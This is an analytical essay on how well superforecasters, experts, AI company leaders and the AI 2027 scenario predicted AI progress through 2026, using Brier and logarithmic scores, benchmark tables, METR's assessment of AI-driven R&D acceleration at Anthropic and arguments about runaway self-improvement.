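The forecaster should also state a probability. The best-known scoring rule, the Brier score, takes the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. When the true chance is 70%, her average is:

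0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If she had claimed to be certain, she would have scored 0 in 70% of cases and 1 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.30. Exaggerating her confidence would therefore have worsened her average score, even though the event was likely.

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, look almost equally bad. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes near-certainty in a wrong forecast much more harshly. Under it, the superforecasters score −3.8 and the experts −2.5, because the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability.

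Anyone judging a forecaster's accuracy also has to count all of that person's predictions. If an executive makes 20 predictions and five come true, an admirer can quote the five and a critic can quote the worst of the other 15.

The timing of a review can bias it even if the reviewer is impartial. If forecasters correctly give each of 100 possible breakthroughs a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, about ten will happen. A reviewer who looks at just those breakthroughs will find only underestimates, even though the forecasts were correct.

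### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened since. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. He suggested that anyone who had expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months instead would have done pretty well.

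Many of his numbers come from LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath tests extremely hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above all three groups' averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
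| Longest software task at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The errors vary greatly in size. Superforecasters underestimated revenue but foresaw most of the growth. On FrontierMath, even a forecaster who was more optimistic than most predicted only about a third of the score that AI achieved.

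The largest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

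LEAP's experts were more accurate about this than the surveyed researchers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the September solution holds up, that forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The timing was more surprising, because 60% spread evenly over 15 years is only 4% a year.

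Todd has reasons to want short timelines to look accurate. 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, has ties to effective altruism and advises people to work on AGI. But he also published his own failed forecasts, including one that gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027.

His choice of questions matters more than his motives, because the questions lean towards mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has advanced especially fast. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A review that gave more weight to the wider economy would find less underestimation.

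The July date of the review also favoured his conclusion, because a revenue forecast for the end of December could already have proved too low but couldn't yet have proved too high. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion, which he concedes may prove too optimistic. The timing can't explain the FrontierMath result, though, because the gap was enormous and the score was unlikely to fall.

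The finding about company leaders is the least secure because executives choose what to predict, when to predict it and how vaguely to put it. LEAP's participants answered numerical questions that someone else had written, so "32% instead of 94%" is much easier to verify than "slightly too optimistic".

### Earlier tournaments and surveys

Forecasters had made the same kind of error before. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. On average they beat a forecaster who treated every outcome as equally likely, but their average logarithmic score was about a third of the site's usual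 figure for questions with numerical answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides the best comparison of superforecasters with experts because both groups answered the same questions. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

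| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This supports Todd's ranking of the two groups, but the four results are not independent evidence, because they all reflect surprisingly fast improvement in language models. If they count as a single result, that result is only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Treating the four as independent would raise the ratio to about 65.

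The two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't cautious about every new technology. A typical individual forecaster did worse than a formula that continued the existing trend, though the formula had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

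Superforecasters may have since corrected their error. In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, their forecast for when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Todd's ranking covers the past 18 months and may not hold for the next 18.

People with short timelines did well in a survey the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

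| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
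| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This self-selected group with short timelines was almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Months later, Todd answered LEAP's question on the same test and expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the group had expected for the end of 2025. The group's forecast for this test was therefore more accurate than that of a panel of experts and superforecasters.

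The same people expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. They started from an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a more accurate figure would have raised a typical forecast only to about $19 billion.

### An expert forecast nearly reached in 18 days

Even a precise forecast can be hard to judge. For example, in LEAP's spring 2026 wave, which opened on 20 April, the median expert expected AI's time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

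Time horizons tend to grow by doubling, so the expected and measured growth are best compared in doublings:

Expected in 255 days: log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings

Measured after 18 days: log₂(3.1 / 1.5) = 1.05 doublings

In 7% of the forecast period, AI had made 89% of the progress that experts expected by December. That pace suggested the experts had seriously underestimated progress, though they would have been slightly too optimistic if no better model had appeared after May. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. If he was right, the experts' forecast would be well below the final result.

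METR's figure also moves in jumps, because it rises only when METR tests a better model. Todd dates the three-hour result to April, presumably because the model was already out by then. Some of the experts' apparent error was therefore about a model that already existed while they were answering.

METR's own staff have underestimated progress too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks 24 hours long, up from about five hours at the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March, so her forecast left room for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. But she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR has few tasks that long. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which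 is too wide to judge almost any forecast by.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

The *AI 2027* scenario includes many numbers, partly so that people can check them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on those numbers had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%.

A pace of 65% means that whatever takes 65 days in the scenario takes 100 days in reality. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months later. At a constant pace, reality would get there after:

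33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

33 / 0.75 = 44 months, or the end of 2028

A constant pace is a strong assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the date, but AI's help with research could bring it forward.

Individual predictions varied widely around that average. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Todd adds that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

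The group's measured accuracy also depends on which of its forecasts is checked. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group had shared with readers, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they published all the predictions and results in a spreadsheet. They also chose an unflattering way to combine the results. Averaging by category gave 65%, while averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% and taking the median would have given 84%.

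One scenario from early 2025 runs about a third too fast, but it is still one of the more accurate forecasts from that period. Many people dismissed it at the time as far too fast.

### Musk, Amodei and Altman

Executives' most famous predictions have done much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by early September and marked only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as correct. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, and five predictions from different speakers can't establish how reliable executives are as a group.

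The site lists Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 as a miss. The prediction is defensible only if "smarter" is defined by contests such as the Olympiad, where AI already outperformed nearly everyone. By a broader definition it was clearly wrong, because at the end of 2025 the best systems still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's tasks, which involve simple office work such as adding page numbers to a document.

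Amodei's prediction about programming is harder to judge. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, which is right if he meant all code worldwide, but he may have been thinking of companies like his own.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Claude's share would be 87.5% if engineers still typed as many lines as before, and 90% if they typed 20% fewer. So Amodei's prediction may have been roughly right for Anthropic, though up to a year late. That fits Todd's rule of thumb that a six-month prediction can take 18 months to come true.

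The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it contributes, because a model can write 90% of a program while a person makes every important decision about it. Anthropic warns that an eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The site also marks Altman as wrong about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. He had written only that the first agents *might* do so, which is almost impossible to disprove. Lifland and Kokotajlo, grading a similar passage in *AI 2027*, found that personal assistants had struggled to attract users while coding agents had grown quickly. Judges could therefore reach different verdicts on Altman's prediction depending on which kind of agent they considered.

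None of the three gave a probability, so we can't tell whether they were confident in their failed predictions or only guessing. If Musk had given his prediction a 20% chance, its failure would have earned him a Brier score of 0.04, close to the perfect score of 0, but the prediction would also have attracted fewer headlines.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Amodei and Altman also say that AI is speeding up AI research, and outsiders could do little to check this claim until METR examined Anthropic from the inside. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed unpublished data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

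METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark, and may not hold for messier work.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. That score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

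Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tailor its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing didn't cause the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for about 80%. With a pace of 1.9, AI alone would then have raised the pace to:

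1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times the old rate

Lifland and colleagues also arrive at about 1.7.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could describe the kinds of missing evidence and notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

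The cuts affect the most important claims. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that they include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the full version. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, although METR had no financial reason to exaggerate.

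Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress was closer to METR's assessment than the guesses of independent specialists were, including some with short timelines. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

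Anthropic didn't exaggerate its progress in its official documents either, which is evidence that AI companies don't always do so. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

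### The case against runaway self-improvement

Many of the shortest timelines rely on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that could speed it up further, until progress becomes explosive. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already improving itself but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone become explosive.

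A simplified version of the loop shows why its strength matters. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement r times as large. The total is then:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is below 1

If r is 1 or more, the total improvement has no limit. If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger for r to reach 1, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total is only 1.11 to 1.25 times the original improvement. AI would still help researchers, but each round of help would be much smaller than the last.

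Naam's main reason is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources, and AI may have to keep improving just to prevent a slowdown. He also argues that real research is much harder than the tests AI does so well on.

Cotra's own calculation can support him. She reasons that AI's abilities depend on computing power and better methods, so doubling the overall pace without extra computing would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter about equally, the researchers' labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find.

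Cotra is impressed that AI might already make researchers ten times faster. A sceptic would point out that a tenfold increase in speed has only doubled progress, and that the next doubling may require an even larger increase.

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds them up about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure of ten, but such self-reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it thought a staff survey was of little use for assessing risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. As METR understands it, AI also can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

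Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's findings six weeks later weaken this argument but don't refute it. Progress at twice the old rate is a large acceleration, but it would be runaway only if the rate kept rising, and METR has one year of data. Its researchers did hear of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute much more on its own. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

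### From test scores to AGI dates

A forecaster who has been right about AI's progress for two years deserves more trust about the third. People who expected rapid improvement in mathematics and programming understood something that others missed, so their critics should give their next short-term forecasts more weight. This includes company leaders, at least when they predict something specific within about a year.

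The same record is much weaker evidence about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between its participants' short-term accuracy and their views on risks later in the century.

People can agree about how AI will score on tests but disagree about what the tests measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much progress towards AGI high test scores represent. If both expect AI to score 95% on a test, the result can't show which of them is right about when AGI will arrive.

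Revenue is a more practical measure, because customers keep paying only for systems they find useful. Even people with short timelines underestimated it, which counts in their favour. But companies can earn hundreds of billions of dollars from software that helps programmers and still be far from replacing surgeons or electricians.

Some AGI forecasts can eventually be checked. In the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will have assigned that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have assigned that outcome only 0.99 / 0.91 = 1.09 times the probability the experts did, so four more years of waiting would barely help anyone judge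 which forecast was better.
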